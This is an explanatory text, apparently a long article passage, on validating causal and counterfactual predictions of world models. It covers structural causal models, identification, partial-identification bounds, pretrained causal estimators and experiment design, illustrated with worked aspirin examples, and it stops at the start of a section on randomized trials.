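# Validating causal and counterfactual predictions of learned world models

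## What a causal prediction says, and why past data cannot confirm it

A world model is a learned model that predicts how some part of the world behaves, such as the road ahead of a car, a patient on a ward or the customers of a shop, including how it responds to actions. People build world models mostly to consult them before acting. A car's planner, for example, uses one to predict the likely results of braking and steering, then picks between them. Most of the actions a planner considers therefore never happen. We can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, but if the car steers, we never see what would have happened if it had braked.

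### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. An earlier paper, *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008), describes the same levels. Taking aspirin for a headache can illustrate all three.

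Suppose a pharmacist has a year of her customers' headache diaries. She can count how many of the people who took aspirin were free of pain an hour later. This gives her an observational prediction, written P(Y | X = x), which is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x. A customer who asks whether taking an aspirin now will relieve a headache needs an interventional prediction, written P(Y | do(X = x)), which is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside. If the customer takes the tablet and feels well that evening, they may wonder whether the headache would have gone without it. The answer is a counterfactual claim, which describes what would have happened to the same unit (here, one person on one afternoon) under an action it did not receive, given what did happen.

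The recovery rate among people who choose to take aspirin can differ from the rate if everyone were given it, because the people who take it may differ from those who don't. Migraine sufferers, for example, may have learned that aspirin does little for them and so not take it. The takers then have mostly mild headaches, which tend to pass anyway, so their recovery rate would look good even if aspirin had no effect. The type of headache is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes them correlate even when the action does not cause the outcome.

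Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot tell from its sales records, even if the price was once that high, because customers may respond differently to the new rise than they did to the old one, unless the shop exactly reproduces the earlier market conditions. Pearl also points out that someone who can answer every question about imagining can answer those about doing and seeing as well, but that data alone are not enough to get from a lower level to a higher one.

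### Equations, interventions and potential outcomes

To pin down what changes between seeing and doing, one needs a description of how the data come about. The usual one is a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable's value from its direct causes and independent noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest V; a function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background. Draw values for the background, work through the equations in order, and every variable has its value. Many such draws produce the observational distribution. (Their definition also lets two equations share a background variable, which is one way to represent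 a hidden common cause. Giving the hidden cause an equation of its own, as model B does below, comes to the same thing.)

An intervention do(X = x) edits this set of equations by replacing the equation for X with X = x. The other equations and the distribution of the background variables stay the same. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the ordinary distribution of Y in the edited model. The idea predates the notation. Bareinboim and colleagues note that it seems to have started with econometricians in the 1940s, and Strotz and Wold called it "wiping out" in 1960.

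A dice game from the same chapter shows how much the edit matters. Someone rolls two dice, U₁ and U₂, and reports only their sum, X = U₁ + U₂, and their difference, Y = U₁ − U₂. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is certain to be 0. Now suppose the reporter decides to announce a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. This intervention, do(X = 2), removes the equation X = U₁ + U₂ but doesn't affect the dice, so the difference is 0 with probability only 1/6.

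The same edit, made for a single case, defines a potential outcome. A case is one setting u of the background, such as one patient and everything relevant about that patient. With u fixed, replacing the equation for X with X = x and solving for Y gives Y_x(u), the value Y would take in that case if X were set to x. If a treatment is either given or not, each person has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with treatment and Y₀ without it. The average treatment effect (ATE) is E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], the mean outcome if everyone were treated minus the mean outcome if no one were.

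Each person has two potential outcomes, Y₁ if treated and Y₀ if untreated, and any record shows only one of them. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, use this to restate the upper two levels of the hierarchy, doing and imagining. Questions about doing can be answered from the separate population distributions of Y₁ and Y₀. Questions about imagining usually depend on how Y₁ and Y₀ are related within the same person, and sometimes on one particular person's values.

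Some statisticians are uneasy with the do-operator. A review on a statistics blog at Columbia University, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), contains the remark that it does not make sense "as a general construct". It is clear what it means to set whether someone takes a tablet, but much less clear what it means to set body weight, because diet and surgery both lower weight and may affect health quite differently. Wu and Wang address this by assuming that the treatment has only one version and that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Anyone testing a world model would benefit from asking early what setting X would involve, because the experiment cannot be run without an answer.

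### Two models that fit the same records

In the diary example, let X = 1 if a person took the tablet and Y = 1 if the headache was gone an hour later. In both models below, N is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that represents everything else that affects recovery.

In model A, a person with a headache takes a tablet (X = 1) or doesn't (X = 0) according to a fair coin flip. The headache clears (Y = 1) if N < 0.2 + 0.6X, where N is uniform on [0, 1], so it clears with probability 0.8 after a tablet and 0.2 without one.

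In model B, a hidden fair coin U determines the type of headache, mild if U = 1 and migraine if U = 0. The equation for the tablet is X = U, so people with mild headaches take it and people with migraines do not. The headache clears (Y = 1) if N < 0.2 + 0.6U, so mild headaches clear with probability 0.8 and migraines with probability 0.2. X does not appear in the equation for Y.

| | Model A | Model B |
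|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(X = 1, Y = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 0)) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average treatment effect | 0.6 | 0 |

The top four rows give the whole observational distribution, which is the same for both models. For the interventional rows, we first replace X = U with X = 1 in model B, so everybody takes the tablet, including migraine sufferers. This changes only the equation for X, so U is still a fair coin and the chance of recovery is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Setting X = 0 gives the same result. In model A, the equation for Y contains X, so the chance of recovery is 0.2 when X is set to 0 and 0.8 when X is set to 1.

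The models also differ about whether the customer who took a tablet and recovered would have recovered without it. Under model B, the customer certainly would have. Under model A, recovery after a tablet means that N was below 0.8, and recovery without one requires N below 0.2, so the chance is 0.2/0.8, or one in four. Other equations with the same recovery probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, can give a different figure.

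Testing on held-back data, the normal practice in machine learning, cannot distinguish model A from model B. In such a test, a model is fitted to one part of the records and scored on the rest. Both models give probability 0.4 to a record of a person who took the tablet and recovered, and they also agree on the probability of each of the other three kinds of record. Their scores are therefore equal on every record, and so on every test set, whatever its size. If the task is to predict Y from X, both models are right 80 per cent of the time, with an expected squared error of 0.16 and an expected log loss of about 0.50. Any other score that depends only on the predictions and the records will also be the same for both models.

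Bayesian updating on the diaries favors neither model, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data, and here that ratio is always 1. An analyst who starts at even odds is still at even odds after a billion diaries. If she then averages the two models, she will predict an effect of 0.3, which is wrong whichever model is true. She would learn far more by giving the tablet to a hundred randomly chosen people, since about 80 of them should recover under model A and about 50 under model B.

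### How easily such pairs arise

Model B comes from model A by one substitution, so it is less contrived than it may look. In model A, X gets its value from a coin, and model B puts that coin in place of X in the equation for Y. As long as nobody interferes, the coin and X are always equal, so the substitution changes no records. When somebody sets X, the two can differ.

The same substitution works equally well on more complicated models. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical population in which a quarter of people are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps those people and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with hypertension, which only resistant people have in this population. In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated patients, so the drug appears to help. Yet only 25 per cent of the population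 would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The substitution produces another model with identical records in which the drug doesn't influence survival, so we cannot tell from these records whether the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points across the population or has no effect on it.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) works through an example of a similar clinic, where an analyst who ranks two treatments by their recorded recovery rates gets them in the wrong order. The physicians give the first treatment to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover, and the second to everyone else. With one choice of the example's free parameter, the recorded recovery rates are 0 and 37.5 per cent. If the whole population received the same treatment, the first would cure 40 per cent and the second 30 per cent.

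Past data can fail to settle a causal prediction even when there are no hidden common causes. Another pair of models in Bareinboim and colleagues shows this with three on-off variables. In the forward model, X is a fair coin, Z copies X with occasional errors, and Y copies Z with occasional errors. In the backward model, Y is the fair coin, Z copies Y, and X copies Z, with the same error rates. The two models produce the same distribution of records, including the independence of X and Y once Z is known. With an error rate of 10 per cent at each step, setting X = 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward model and 0.5 in the backward one.

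A lack of correlation is no safer as a guide to causation. Suppose two models each depend on two independent fair coin tosses, U₁ and U₂, recorded as 0 or 1. In the first model, X = U₁ and Y = U₂, so X has no effect on Y. In the second, X = 1 exactly when the coins match, and Y equals U₁, except that Y is also 1 when X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. That combination never occurs without intervention, because X is 0 when the coins differ. In data from either model, X and Y therefore look like two unrelated fair coins. If X is set to 1 from outside, however, Y = 1 with probability 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second. This is perhaps the hardest case in the chapter for anyone testing a world model, because the mechanism has no effect on the logged data and changes Y only when someone intervenes on X.

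How much of this applies to a given world model depends on how the actions in its training data came about. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, observe that standard generative models fit only a joint density of the variables, which is the level of seeing. A better training objective does not lift them out of it: as Pearl argues, a system that optimizes some property of the observed data, and refers to nothing beyond them, stays at that level whatever the property is. A log of a robot that picked its movements at random is another matter, because there the actions really did come from outside. Logs of human driving fall in between. Drivers brake for things that the camera may have missed, and a model that learns from the footage may take the braking for a sign of danger, or even its cause. (Pearl's further remark, that no learning machine in operation could answer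 questions about new interventions, was about the systems of 2018. The argument about data does not depend on it.)

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that such pairs are typical. For almost every SCM, knowing the answers to all observational questions is not enough to answer every question about interventions, and knowing the answers to all interventional questions is not enough to answer every counterfactual question.

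The precise version of the theorem covers every SCM whose equations contain no loops, over a fixed list of recorded variables that each have finitely many possible values. Statements at level 1 are about probabilities such as P(Y = y). Level 2 adds probabilities of single potential outcomes, P(Y_x = y), and level 3 adds joint probabilities of several potential outcomes, such as P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0). Two models agree at a level if exactly the same statements at that level are true in both. A higher level j *collapses* to a lower level i, relative to the true model M*, if every model that agrees with M* at level i also agrees with it at level j. Correlations would be enough for every causal conclusion if level 2 collapsed to level 1, and controlled experiments would settle every counterfactual if level 3 collapsed to level 2. The theorem is that the set of models relative to which any collapse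 occurs has measure zero.

Measure here is a kind of volume. The proof groups together models that agree at level 3 and represents each group as a point in a region of a many-dimensional cube. A set of measure zero takes up no volume in that region, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper takes up no area. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have probability 0 of being one with a collapse, even though such SCMs exist.

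For every structural causal model (SCM), not just almost every one, there is another with the same observational distribution but different interventional distributions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) also contains this result. A typical SCM also has a counterpart that agrees with it on every experiment but differs on some counterfactual, though here there are exceptions, such as fully deterministic systems.

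Nature may not choose its mechanisms at random, so real systems could all be exceptions. Ibeling and Icard address a version of this worry, that "measure zero" depends on the choice of measure, by proving a counterpart of the result that does not use a measure. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if some sequence of statistical tests keeps false acceptances below a fixed bound and, if the hypothesis is true, converges on it as data accumulate. By that standard, nobody could verify that a system is an exception whose experimental results determine its counterfactuals, even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment. The system could still be an exception, but anyone who relies on that is making an assumption.

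### What assumptions add

The theorem still allows a particular question to have a definite answer when others do not, because collapse requires all of them to have one. More importantly, the definition of collapse compares M* with every model over the same variables, however odd. If background knowledge rules some of those out, the remaining models may agree on the answer.

In the headache example, suppose the pharmacist knows that nothing hidden influences both who takes the tablet and who recovers, and that recovery an hour later cannot influence the earlier choice. These assumptions rule out Model B, and the effect calculated from the diaries is 0.6. Researchers call an answer identifiable when the available kind of data and the stated assumptions allow only that answer. Some assumptions are strong enough to determine nearly everything. Ibeling and Icard cite the case of linear equations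 with non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, where passive observation is enough to learn the whole model. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that in parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists may know the mechanisms well enough to compute any causal answer directly.

Researchers well outside Pearl's school also accept that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of three frameworks for the subject, starts from this point. A good fit to the data may give those assumptions no support. Pearl describes a diagram in which one recorded variable Z influences both X and Y, X influences Y, and nothing else connects the three variables. The diagram yields a formula for the effect of X on Y, but no pattern in the data on X, Y and Z could count against the diagram. Confidence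 in the resulting number therefore has to come from prior reasons for believing the diagram.

Advice and safety checks require predictions about the effects of actions. The Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio, is a non-agentic system that has no goals of its own and estimates probabilities by Bayesian reasoning over causal hypotheses. A user might ask it which of two treatments to give, or how likely another AI system's planned action is to cause harm. Both are questions about do(action). Suppose the action is opening a valve, and plant records show that harm almost never followed. If the operators opened the valve only after checking that the pipe was empty, the low rate reflects their checking. A safety check that used P(harm | action) instead of P(harm | do(action)) would let another system open the valve on a full pipe. A perfect score on the plant's past records would not reveal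 this problem.

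## Deciding what evidence a claim needs

Before testing a causal prediction, an evaluator can write the claim as a query, list the available data and the assumptions they are prepared to defend, and check whether these together allow only one answer. If they do, past records may be enough. Otherwise, the evaluator can still work out the range of possible answers and which experiment would narrow that range.

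### From a claim to a query

"Aspirin works" is too vague to test. It might mean that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is high, which would be true even of a useless tablet if most headaches pass within the hour. It might mean that the average treatment effect is above zero. Or it might mean that the tablet helps people with migraines, which is a claim about a conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the mean effect among people who share some recorded characteristic. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) warn in *Causal Foundation Models* that an average over everyone can hide strong effects in parts of the population. A pharmacist advising migraine sufferers therefore needs the CATE.

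The claim "braking avoids the collision" from a car's world model is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify how hard the car brakes or what counts as avoiding the collision. A testable version would give the probability that the gap to the car ahead stays above two meters for the next five seconds, given do(full braking) and the current speeds and distance.

The next step is to list the available data and the assumptions. The most important fact about the data is how the recorded actions were chosen: at random, by a known rule, or by people who knew things that the records leave out. The list of assumptions should include those that seem too obvious to mention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, point out that causal assumptions are often untestable with the data at hand, and sometimes with any data. Readers therefore need to see the list to judge the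 answer.

Stith and colleagues define a query as identifiable if any two data-generating processes that the assumptions allow, and that produce the same distribution of records, also give the same answer to the query. Models A and B from the previous section produce the same distribution but give different values for the tablet's effect, so that effect is not identifiable until some assumption rules out one of them. The definition supposes unlimited records, so even an identifiable effect can be hard to estimate from a few hundred.

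### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

Suppose the pharmacist's diaries also record the type of headache, Z. She can then compute the effect of the tablet if three conditions hold:

- **Consistency.** People who took the tablet show the outcome Y₁ that they would have had if someone had given it to them. This fails when the recorded action differs from the proposed one. Human drivers usually press the brake gradually, for example, so their logs may not show what happens when a planner applies full braking at once.
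- **Positivity.** Among people with each type of headache, some take the tablet and some do not.
- **No unmeasured confounding**, also known as ignorability. Among people with the same type of headache, the choice to take the tablet is independent of the potential outcomes Y₁ and Y₀.

(As in the previous section, the tablet must also have only one version, and one person's tablet must not affect another person's headache.) Under these conditions, the back-door adjustment formula gives the interventional prediction:

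P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

We can see why by splitting the population by type of headache. We get the chance of recovery if everyone took the tablet by averaging Y₁ within each type, then averaging across types, weighted by how common each type is. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the people of each type who took the tablet have the same average Y₁ as everyone of that type. By consistency, their recorded outcomes are their values of Y₁. Positivity guarantees that some people of each type took the tablet.

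Here are 1,000 invented diaries:

| Headache | Took tablet | Of these, recovered | No tablet | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Migraine | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |

In the bottom row, the recovery rate is 40 percentage points higher with the tablet, but within each headache type it is only 10 points higher. Half the diaries describe mild headaches, so the formula gives a recovery probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 with the tablet and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 without it, an effect of 0.10. The raw comparison overstates the effect because 80 per cent of the takers had mild headaches, against 20 per cent of the others.

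The pharmacist can check positivity by looking for empty cells. Model B would fail this check, because even perfect records of headache type would contain no migraine sufferer who took a tablet. She cannot use the table to check for unmeasured confounding. If poor sleep also influences the choice and the recovery, these columns would not show it. Stith and colleagues call this inability to check the main drawback of the approach. Sensitivity analysis and falsification tests, which a later section covers, can expose some failures.

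Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. If the pharmacist also adjusted for whether the pain had eased after half an hour, she would remove part of the effect she wanted to measure, because the tablet would already have started working by then.

### When nobody recorded the confounder

Front-door adjustment can work without the confounder if a recorded variable M carries the whole effect of the action. Let M = 1 if a blood test shortly after the choice finds aspirin. The headache type may influence both who takes a tablet and who recovers, but it must not influence the blood test except through the tablet, and the tablet must not affect recovery except through aspirin in the blood. The formula is then:

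P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(M = m | X = x) Σ_x′ P(Y = 1 | M = m, X = x′) P(X = x′)

Suppose the test finds aspirin in 90 per cent of people who took the tablet. It also finds aspirin in 10 per cent of people who didn't, because they took a cold remedy that contains it. So the tablet raises the chance of aspirin in the blood by 0.8. If recovery is 10 percentage points more common with aspirin in the blood, among both takers and non-takers, the tablet raises the chance of recovery by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

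Another approach needs an instrument, a variable that changes the action but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose the pharmacist mails free samples to a random half of her customers. Of those who receive one, 70 per cent take a tablet at their next headache and 54 per cent recover. Of the rest, 30 per cent take a tablet and 50 per cent recover. Dividing the difference in recovery by the difference in tablet-taking gives 0.04/0.40 = 0.10.

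That is the effect among people who take a tablet only because they received a sample, provided the sample doesn't discourage anyone from taking one. It may differ from the effect on the whole population, which an instrument generally narrows only to a range.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for all of these methods and for proximal identification, which uses two noisy measurements of the hidden confounder. For a given world model, the hard part is usually finding a mediator or an instrument that plausibly meets the conditions.

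### What the identification algorithms decide

Real systems can have dozens of variables, and an evaluator may not see which of these formulas applies, or whether some other formula would. Algorithms can determine this from the evaluator's query and causal diagram. In the diagram, arrows mark possible influences between recorded variables, and two-headed arrows mark possible hidden common causes. Tian and Pearl showed in 2002 how to split such a diagram into groups of variables linked by hidden causes. Shpitser and Pearl published a complete algorithm, known as ID, in 2006.

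ID either returns a formula for computing P(y | do(x)) from the distribution of the records or reports that none exists. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) explains that ID finds no formula exactly when the diagram contains a structure called a hedge. In that case, two models can fit the diagram and produce the same distribution of records but give different values of P(y | do(x)). The simplest example is the diagram for the headache diaries, which has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both. Models A and B both fit that diagram.

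Failure therefore means the evaluator needs other data or stronger assumptions, since a better analysis of the same records won't help. Later extensions also accept experimental data. Bareinboim and Pearl showed in 2012 how experiments on other variables can make an effect computable when nobody can intervene on X itself, and Lee and colleagues extended this in 2019 to arbitrary collections of experiments.

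None of these algorithms checks whether the diagram is right. They also use only the diagram, so adding an assumption about the form of the equations, such as linearity, can sometimes determine an answer where ID returns failure.

### How much the records say without further assumptions

When a query is not identifiable, the records still rule out some answers. Partial identification means deriving the range that remains. For the records that models A and B share, split the population by what people chose:

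P(Y₁ = 1) = P(X = 1, Y₁ = 1) + P(X = 0, Y₁ = 1)

By consistency, the first term is P(X = 1, Y = 1), which is 0.4. The second term concerns the half of the population who took no tablet. Anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered with one, so this term lies between 0 and 0.5. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is therefore in [0.4, 0.9]. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is in [0.1, 0.1 + 0.5] = [0.1, 0.6]. The effect therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

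Bellot and Dhir (2026) give the general formula in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*: P(x, y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ P(x, y) + P(x′), where x′ is the action other than x. They credit bounds of this type to Manski (1990) and to Tian and Pearl (2000). People usually call these bounds no-assumption bounds, although they rely on consistency.

For a yes-or-no action and outcome, the range for the average effect always has width 1, half the width possible before seeing the data. The lower end is minus the share of people who took the tablet and stayed ill or skipped it and recovered, and the upper end is the share of everyone else. The range therefore always includes zero, so without a further assumption, records of this kind can never show that an action helps or harms on average.

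The range narrows considerably if we assume that the tablet never prevents a recovery. The tenth of the population who recovered without it would then also have recovered with it, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is at least 0.5. The same assumption implies that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is at most 0.5 and that the effect lies in [0, 0.8]. Reporting the range with and without the assumption shows how much of the conclusion depends on it.

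Some decisions need only a range of possible values for each action. If the worst case for one action is better than the best case for another, we can choose between them without testing either. Park and Lee discard actions this way, using bounds derived from data on other environments. In the headache example, the ranges [0.4, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.6] overlap, so they don't determine which action is better.

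### Prior odds that observational data cannot move

Bounds give a range without weighting the values in it, whereas a Bayesian model weights them and reports an expected effect. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 for model A, where the effect is 0.6, over model B, where it is 0, the expected effect is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. The diaries cannot shift these odds, so collecting more of them leaves the expected effect at 0.54. With prior odds of 1 to 9, it would have stayed at 0.06. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from the prior, though either could be mistaken for a finding from a huge dataset.

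Now someone gives the tablet to one customer picked at random, and the headache persists. This outcome has probability 0.2 under model A and 0.5 under model B, so the odds in favour of A fall by a factor of 2.5, from 9 to 1 to 3.6 to 1. The expected effect falls to about 0.47. A recovery would have raised the odds in favour of A by a factor of 1.6.

If a customer chooses to take the tablet and the headache persists, the odds do not move, because that is just one more diary.

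If 50 of 100 randomly chosen customers recover after receiving the tablet, the odds end up more than 500 million to one in favor of B.

With more than two hypotheses, observational data eliminate those that predict the wrong records. Bellot and Dhir prove that, as records accumulate, the probability distribution over the answer converges to the prior restricted to the models that reproduce the records. If the prior gives some weight to every possible model, the range of answers with any remaining probability converges to the bounds. A prior that leaves models out can make this range much narrower, and the system will then look confident without support from the data.

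For variables with finitely many values, Bellot and Dhir construct a prior that covers every possible SCM. In the headache example, there are eight types of people, defined by whether they would naturally take the tablet and whether they would recover always, never, only with the tablet or only without it. A prior that spreads its weight over every way of dividing the population among these types covers every possible SCM for these two variables.

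An evaluator can check for this problem in any Bayesian world model by changing the prior odds between hypotheses that fit the records equally well. If the model's answer changes, the records alone don't determine it.

### Why larger neural networks do not help

Training a neural network on more records doesn't guarantee that it will find the true mechanisms, even if the network is large enough to approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) shows that the causal hierarchy theorem applies to neural models too. It introduces neural causal models, which are SCMs whose equations are neural networks. For example, one network might compute X from random noise, and another might compute Y from X and noise that it can share with the first. Such a pair can reproduce model A or model B, and extra capacity only adds more models that fit the diaries.

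Xia therefore builds a causal diagram into the networks. The diagram determines which variables each network receives as input and which networks share noise. An algorithm then checks whether an effect is identifiable under these constraints and, if so, estimates it. By the same logic, one can roughly check any flexible model by training it twice to match the same records, pushing the predicted effect up in one run and down in the other. If both runs match the records but their effects differ, the records and constraints do not determine the effect.

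Someone still has to supply the causal diagram. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that this is difficult in high-dimensional settings, and that training is harder there too. Nobody can draw one over the pixels of a driving video, for example. Xia and Bareinboim propose grouping low-level variables such as pixels into higher-level ones such as objects, which leaves fewer arrows to justify.

### What pretrained causal estimators assume

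Several recent systems take a whole dataset as input and estimate a causal effect without further training. Many are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from simulated datasets. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first. In each of millions of simulations, a program draws a random SCM, generates observational records from it, then sets the treatment in the same SCM and generates the outcomes. The network is trained to predict the outcome from the observational records, a unit's characteristics and the treatment setting. The simulations provide the experimental results that are missing from real records.

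Robertson and colleagues prove that this training minimizes the gap between the network's predictions and the true interventional distributions, averaged over the simulated SCMs. They stress that this does not mean the network can estimate every causal effect. Given the headache diaries, a perfectly trained network would output the average effect across the simulated worlds that could have produced them. If nine in ten of those worlds were like model A and the rest like model B, it would output 0.54. The output still depends on prior odds, but they are now set in the simulator's code, where a user is less likely to look for them.

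One of Do-PFN's tests involves an unobserved confounder, which makes the effect unidentifiable. The network had lower errors than the methods compared with it, and its wide predictions covered the true outcomes about as often as they should. But the test datasets were also simulated, so the good calibration shows only that the network has learned how often different worlds occur in a simulator. Robertson and colleagues say that its performance elsewhere depends critically on whether the simulated SCMs capture real-world complexity.

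In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh Meresht, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) train their network only on simulated processes without unmeasured confounding. It should output about 0.6 for the diaries, because model B violates the assumption behind all its training data. The network that Bellot and Dhir trained on their all-inclusive prior outputs a range. In CausalFM, the system introduced in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), the user establishes from domain knowledge that the effect is identifiable, and the network only estimates it.

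| System | What its simulated training data assume | What it should give for the headache diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | A broad mix of SCMs, some with hidden confounders | An average that depends on the mix |
| CausalPFN | No unmeasured confounding | About 0.6 |
| CausalFM | A setting that the user must justify, such as back-door or instrumental variable | About 0.6 if the user vouches for no unmeasured confounding |
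| Bellot and Dhir's network | Any SCM over variables with finitely many values | A range close to [−0.2, 0.8] |

Bellot and Dhir have tested their network only on systems of two yes-or-no variables. With 400 records, its ranges were as wide on average as those of an older sampling method. The network took about 25 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the older method.

Later work examines what happens when the simulated worlds differ from the real one. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls the resulting distortion "prior-induced confounding bias". *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) notes that an unsuitable training prior can leave estimates biased even with unlimited data. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) proposes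 training on both potential outcomes of each simulated unit, so that their shared noise cancels out. This can make estimates more precise, but it does not change which effects can be identified from the records.

Jung and colleagues tested Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM on 40 simulated worlds. For each world, they kept the data and the true effects fixed and changed only which variables the estimators were given: the confounder, a mediator, an instrument or a pair of noisy measurements. None of the three was best in every setting. CausalFM had the lowest error with an instrument. In the other settings, the best results came from combining TabPFN, a general-purpose prediction network, with an explicit causal formula for each setting.

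Jung and colleagues also altered the worlds themselves. In one variant, they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, which leaves the treatment effect unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates still moved a good deal. This was almost unavoidable, because CausalPFN assumes that every confounder is observed, and here the confounder was hidden. Only a mediator was recorded, and they withheld it from CausalPFN to avoid adjusting for a consequence of the treatment. In the other variant, they doubled the true effect, and Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly. An evaluator who receives an effect estimate from any of these systems should add the simulator's assumptions to the inventory, and should probably work out the identification separately.

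### Choosing the experiment that narrows the range most

Bounds also help to decide what to test. In the headache example, the effect has a range of width 1. Giving the tablet to a large random sample would fix P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and leave only the uncertainty about P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), halving the width to 0.5. Withholding the tablet from a large random sample would also halve it, but only because half the population takes the tablet. The range for each action is as wide as the share of people who did not take that action, so testing the rarer action narrows the range for the effect more. If only one customer in ten took tablets, giving them out would reduce the width by 0.9, while withholding them would reduce it by only 0.1.

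Maringgele and Etesami extend this idea to larger systems. For each possible result of an experiment, they compute in advance how wide the range for the query would still be. They subtract the largest of these widths from the current width. The difference, which they call epistemic potency, is the least that the experiment will narrow the range, whatever its result. The goal is to find the set of experiments with the highest potency within a budget. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

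Much of the search is unnecessary. Running an experiment adds nothing if ID can compute its result from existing records. An experiment is also useless on its own if its result depends only on mechanisms unconnected to the query, which a program can check from the diagram. On randomly generated diagrams, these two rules eliminated 74 per cent of candidate experiments on average. On 11 standard benchmark networks, they eliminated 63 per cent.

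Maringgele and Etesami demonstrate the method by estimating the average effect of physical activity on not having diabetes, using data on 5,833 people from NHANES 2017–2018, a US health survey. Under their assumed causal diagram, the data only show that the effect lies between −0.445 and 0.419, a range of width 0.864. A trial that made people active would be guaranteed to narrow this range by at least 0.50, and one that made people inactive by at least 0.36. A trial that changed people's health insurance would not be guaranteed to narrow it at all.

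The lowest-cost useful candidate was to fix the share of people who would develop diabetes if active but not if inactive. An analyst would usually assume this value, because it concerns the same person under both conditions. Maringgele and Etesami deliberately count assumptions alongside experiments and give each a cost. Fixing this share guarantees a reduction of 0.44, at half the cost of either trial. Combining it with the trial of activity guarantees no more than that trial alone, while combining it with the trial of inactivity guarantees 0.78. Picking the best single trial first would therefore lead to the wrong pair.

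If the analyst assumes that activity never causes diabetes, the effect lies between 0.074 and 0.419, so activity appears beneficial. Without a trial, the sign of the effect would depend on that assumption and on the diagram. The calculation also treats the survey frequencies as exact probabilities, so a real range would be somewhat wider.

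## Testing a predicted effect with a randomized experiment

In a randomized experiment, the experimenter assigns the action at random. The pharmacist might toss a coin for each customer with a headache and give them a tablet if it lands heads. Migraine sufferers are then as likely to get a tablet as anyone else, and so are poor sleepers and people with any other trait she didn't record. This makes a trial the best available check on an interventional prediction, but its results are noisy. Much of the work of scoring a world model against trials is separating that noise from the model's errors.

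### What random assignment guarantees

Suppose we could see both potential outcomes for four customers, where 1 means that the headache clears within the hour:

| Customer | With a tablet (Y₁) | Without one (Y₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 |

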